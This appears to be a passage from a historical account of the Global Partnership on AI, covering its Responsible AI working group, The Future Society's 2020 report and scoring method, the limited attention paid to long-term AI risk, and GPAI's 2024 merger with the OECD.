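Two centres of expertise gave the working groups administrative and research support and planned the plenary. The Montréal centre supported the groups on responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre, run by INRIA, supported the other two. According to FCC Singapore's copy of the launch text, the founders expected GPAI's technical work to supply evidence for the OECD's policy work. The OECD therefore kept the leading role on policy.

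GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020), the Responsible AI group's first report, opens with a notice that its contents are the experts' personal opinions and do not necessarily reflect the views of their employers, GPAI, the OECD or the members of either. The group's 2021 and 2022 reports carry similar notices. Governments could not dictate what the experts they had chosen wrote, and they did not have to act on the reports. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI*, the expert reports did not need the members' approval. If an expert had persuaded colleagues to include a warning about extinction, it would not have committed any government to that view.

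### Thirty members and seven observers

GPAI's founding members designated the experts in its Responsible AI group, except for any whom UNESCO recommended. In November 2020 the group had 30 members living in 17 countries. Nineteen came from universities, five from companies, four from non-profits and two from the public sector. The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montréal and the robotics researcher Raja Chatila of the Sorbonne, wanted a better balance between sectors and more members from the Global South.

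GPAI listed nobody as affiliated with FLI, CSER or FHI. The closest members were Jack Clark of OpenAI, Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind and Vincent Müller, who had surveyed AI experts with Nick Bostrom. These three made up a tenth of the group. Stuart Russell was one of seven observers. GPAI gave only one affiliation for most people, so readers could not tell from the list whether someone also advised an existential-risk group.

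Three members were based in Britain, home to CSER and FHI. They were presumably Kohli, the Oxford professor Marta Kwiatkowska and Roger Taylor of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. As with the OECD's expert group, Britain seems not to have put forward anyone from CSER or FHI.

At least three of the four non-profit seats went to people who worked on problems other than existential risk. Matthias Spielkamp came from AlgorithmWatch, which later criticised a focus on AGI alone. Julie Owono came from the internet rights group Internet Sans Frontières, and Wanda Muñoz worked on humanitarian disarmament at SEHLAC Mexico. It would therefore have been unreasonable to complain that people worried about extinction had taken these seats from campaigners on present harms.

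In November 2020 Bengio and Chatila wrote that AI could harm "individuals and whole communities" if people developed or used it in "careless or devious ways". They did not mention a danger to humanity as a whole, and Bengio did not sign FLI's letter calling for a pause until 2023. His role as chair therefore does not show that he already held his 2023 views.

### The Future Society's contract

On 25 August 2020 the working group decided that its first project would be a review of existing efforts to promote responsible AI. *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* (Bengio and Chatila, 2020) invited bids from anyone who could help to prepare it. Nine proposals arrived by the deadline of 20 September. A committee of nine volunteers from the group, including Chatila, Müller and Francesca Rossi of IBM, judged them in two rounds and chose The Future Society on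 28 September. The Future Society delivered its report on 23 November.

The result was The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI* (2020). Nicolas Miailhe, who had belonged to the OECD's expert group, directed the research, and Nicolas Moës was one of the three analysts. Moës, who had openly stated worries about AGI, therefore helped to prepare GPAI's first report on responsible AI, though as a contractor's analyst and not as a member.

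The Future Society had some freedom under the contract. The working group had already set the subject, the deadline and the three tasks, which were to catalogue existing initiatives, analyse the promising ones and recommend new ones. But The Future Society designed the scoring system, gave the scores and drafted the recommendations. The co-chairs wrote that it acted independently of the working group. It had to deal with over 400 comments on its online drafts. The volunteers' committee met twice in November to debate the final recommendations.

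The report's best-known recommendation, to create new internal committees, probably began with the working group. The co-chairs were already exploring the idea on 5 October, when The Future Society had only just presented its plan of work. The Future Society recommended the committees in its first draft three weeks later, and in the final version it credited the working group with choosing their subjects. The group then cited the report when it set up the committees, so anyone who read only the published documents would think it had accepted a consultant's idea.

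### From 214 initiatives to 30

The Future Society's catalogue held 214 initiatives in November 2020, including ethical principles, technical standards and applied projects. More than 58 per cent came from Europe and North America, and only 1.4 per cent from Africa. The team then narrowed the list in three steps:

1. It gave each initiative up to five points for its potential to contribute to GPAI's objectives and up to five for diversity and inclusiveness. It dropped any with fewer than seven points in total, which left 64.
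2. It scored those 64 again on both criteria and on two more: effectiveness, including fit with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the OECD AI Principles, and maturity. It kept those with more than 15 points out of 20, which left 35.
3. It removed initiatives that closely resembled a higher-scoring one, which left 30.

No criterion measured how much harm an initiative might prevent, so work on a small chance of an enormous disaster earned no credit for the size of the disaster. An initiative with one point for diversity failed at the first step, even if it had full marks for its potential. A research programme run by a few people at one British university could easily have failed for that reason.

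The two rounds of scores had a correlation of 0.36, which The Future Society took as a reason for confidence in the first round. This is a weak reason, because differences in one score account for about 13 per cent of the differences in the other, and both rounds used the same two criteria for part of the score. However, the team could compare scores only for the 64 initiatives that had passed, and a comparison among high scorers tends to understate a correlation.

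The Future Society's own work appeared on the shortlist. It was a partner in a project that used AI to check companies' statements on modern slavery, and it named itself among the key institutes behind the Global Governance of AI Roundtable, a yearly meeting in Dubai. The list also included a toolkit from IBM, Rossi's employer, and a knowledge hub from AI Commons, whose Amir Banifatemi was an observer. Some overlap was unavoidable in so small a field. The Future Society acknowledged three limitations, concerning regions, languages and time, but did not list conflicts of interest among them.

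### The Asilomar principles on the shortlist

FLI's Asilomar principles were among the 30. The Future Society's analysis called them "unusual or even unique" for addressing longer-term issues, which some other sets left out or actively avoided. It added that "extremely crucial" matters were being left for later as a result. The passage is the clearest statement of an existential-risk group's case in any document GPAI commissioned that year.

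FLI may have supplied the wording of the entry on Asilomar, though Moës could equally have written it. The Future Society sent a questionnaire to the people behind each shortlisted initiative, and 25 of the 30 gave information. Parts of the entry read like an advocate's answer, for instance where it attributes opposition to "certain vested interests".

The entries also give competing accounts of where the OECD AI Principles came from. According to the entry for IEEE, the engineers' association, the OECD "utilized" the second version of IEEE's ethics guidelines to create them. According to the Japanese entry, the OECD based its text on draft guidelines from 2017. FLI's entry contains no such claim and names California's endorsement as the greatest success of FLI's own principles. If the people behind each initiative supplied these accounts, FLI did not claim influence on the OECD when two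 other organisations did, which is modest evidence that FLI did not believe it had any.

Another shortlisted initiative, from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, dealt specifically with safety. It had so far concentrated on health care, finance and self-driving vehicles. The Future Society listed "internal factions within the AI community" over near-term and long-term concerns as one of the initiative's difficulties.

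### Nine recommendations

The nine recommendations do not repeat the Asilomar entry's concern for the longer term, and none mentions extinction, AGI, self-improving systems or loss of control. The table lists each recommendation with the working group's response from its own November 2020 report.

| The Future Society's recommendation | Working group's response | Nearest point to long-term safety |
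|---|---|---|
| 1. A regular process for choosing the most pressing global issues | Chose themes tied to the development goals | Watching for "weak signals" of new global problems |
| 2. Expert committees on those issues | Planned four, on drug discovery, climate, education and social media | None |
| 3. Shared definitions and measurements of responsible AI | Not among its priorities | Measures of safe behaviour; benchmarks of AI capabilities |
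| 4. A common method for assessing impact | Not among its priorities | Auditing |
| 5. A committee on governance | Planned | Safety and robustness among its aims |
| 6. Coordination between initiatives | Agreed on the need | None |
| 7. Help for policymakers in governing AI | Agreed on the need | None |
| 8. Good practice on diversity and inclusion | Planned for the longer term | None |
| 9. Partnerships to hear from marginalised groups and the Global South | Planned for the longer term | None |

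The third recommendation came closest to technical work on AI safety. The Future Society suggested measuring a system before release, including how far it "avoids corner solutions" and how safely it can explore a problem. In economics, a corner solution is a choice at the edge of what the rules allow. A hospital program told only to shorten waiting times might reach one by discharging every patient. Safe exploration, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage, was a standard topic in AI safety research.

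Someone who knew that research probably wrote or suggested the passage. Moës is an obvious candidate, as are Kohli and Russell, who could both comment on drafts. An ordinary machine learning specialist could also have supplied it.

The passage had little effect. Bengio and Chatila's group called three of the report's four areas "especially pertinent", but left out the one containing the recommendations on measurement and impact. The planned governance committee could still work on audits and measures of safety, but the group did not take up the proposal for shared benchmarks of what AI systems could do.

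The Future Society's tests for future priorities also favoured familiar problems. It asked whether an issue was already high on the agendas of governments and others, whether delay would be harmful, whether AI could help to solve it and whether GPAI was the right forum. Extinction risk from AI would have done badly on the first test in 2020. The third test was framed around AI as the remedy, not the cause, but the group did not apply it strictly, since it chose social media, where AI was part of the problem.

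The group's report ends with a section called "Long-Term Vision", which covers inclusion, cooperation with the OECD and further development goals, such as those on peace and hunger, but not long-termism. The first project in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) was a strategy for using AI responsibly to protect the environment.

### The panel CSER and FHI had hoped for

In their 2019 advice to the UN, Kemp and colleagues had asked for a panel to track AI progress and hoped that the Canadian and French panel would become "truly intergovernmental". Governments joined GPAI and controlled its council. But China was not a founder, and the requirement to endorse the OECD's values kept the partnership closer to a club of like-minded states than to a UN body. GPAI also stayed out of national defence, which ruled out the work on weapons control that Kemp and colleagues had wanted.

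In practice, the founders kept the IPCC's mixture of governments and experts but dropped its main product, the regular assessment of what scientists know. None of the four working groups was assigned to track AI capabilities, even though "foresight" was among the partnership's stated objectives. Experts chose projects and reported on them each year.

The Future Society's second recommendation kept part of the original idea. Each committee would act as a small IPCC for its topic, giving governments advice that reflected the "interdisciplinary scientific consensus", along with a list of major uncertainties. A committee on advanced AI would have fitted this design. Clark, Kohli and Russell, the people best placed to suggest one, all took part in the group, but its reports do not record whether any of them did so.

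Kemp and colleagues had also warned that the panel's access to information needed careful design. GPAI had experts from OpenAI and DeepMind, but they served as individuals, and neither company was required to tell GPAI anything about unreleased systems.

### Merger with the OECD's work

GPAI lasted four years as a separate body. At a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024, its members and the OECD announced an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI name. The OECD (2024) counted 44 countries on six continents among its own members and GPAI's. The OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), published that December, lists lower costs and less duplication among the merger's advantages. Parker had predicted the duplication in 2020, before GPAI existed.

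GPAI and the OECD had been close from the start, sharing a secretariat, principles and many experts. In its 2022 report, the Responsible AI group still described GPAI as "a separate entity from the OECD". Under the new arrangement, countries from both would take part on an equal footing and admit new members by consensus.

According to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge* (2024), the merger was partly meant to bring more developing countries into the debate, but it also showed how hard it was to reach global agreement on AI.

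In their New Delhi declaration, GPAI's ministers acknowledged emerging risks from AI, "particularly advanced AI systems", including risks to safety and security (GPAI 2024). The declaration came eight months after the Bletchley summit, so the ministers were following a change in attitudes that had already begun.

### What the partnership achieved

In *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Montreal Summit* (2020), Joanna Shields, a British technology executive involved in GPAI's first summit, wrote that members "should be proud of what we have achieved so far" and praised the working groups for mobilising quickly during the pandemic. Shields had an interest in GPAI starting well, but the speed, at least, is documented. The Responsible AI group first met on 31 July 2020, and by the end of November it had a catalogue, a commissioned report and plans for five committees, without having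 met in person.

Lasting effects are harder to find. The founders had promised to close the gap between theory and practice, and a company or ministry may well have used one of the partnership's reports. But the partnership did not require governments to respond to its experts. When governments became alarmed about advanced AI in 2023, they met at Bletchley and then set up a scientific panel at the UN instead of using the partnership, which France and Canada had first imagined as an IPCC for AI.

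The United States, whose consent had taken almost two years to win, also lost interest in such efforts. In February 2026 Kratsios, again a White House technology adviser, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

GPAI may have mattered more through the people it brought together. Rossi was a member of its Responsible AI group in 2020, and Russell and Karine Perset of the OECD were observers. In 2023, Rossi and Russell became two of the three co-chairs of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures. The OECD's AI staff had therefore known Russell for at least three years when the OECD wanted someone to lead a discussion of AGI, which gives some support to Moës's view that officials turn to people they already know. But Russell was also among the world's most famous AI researchers, and the OECD might have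 invited him anyway.
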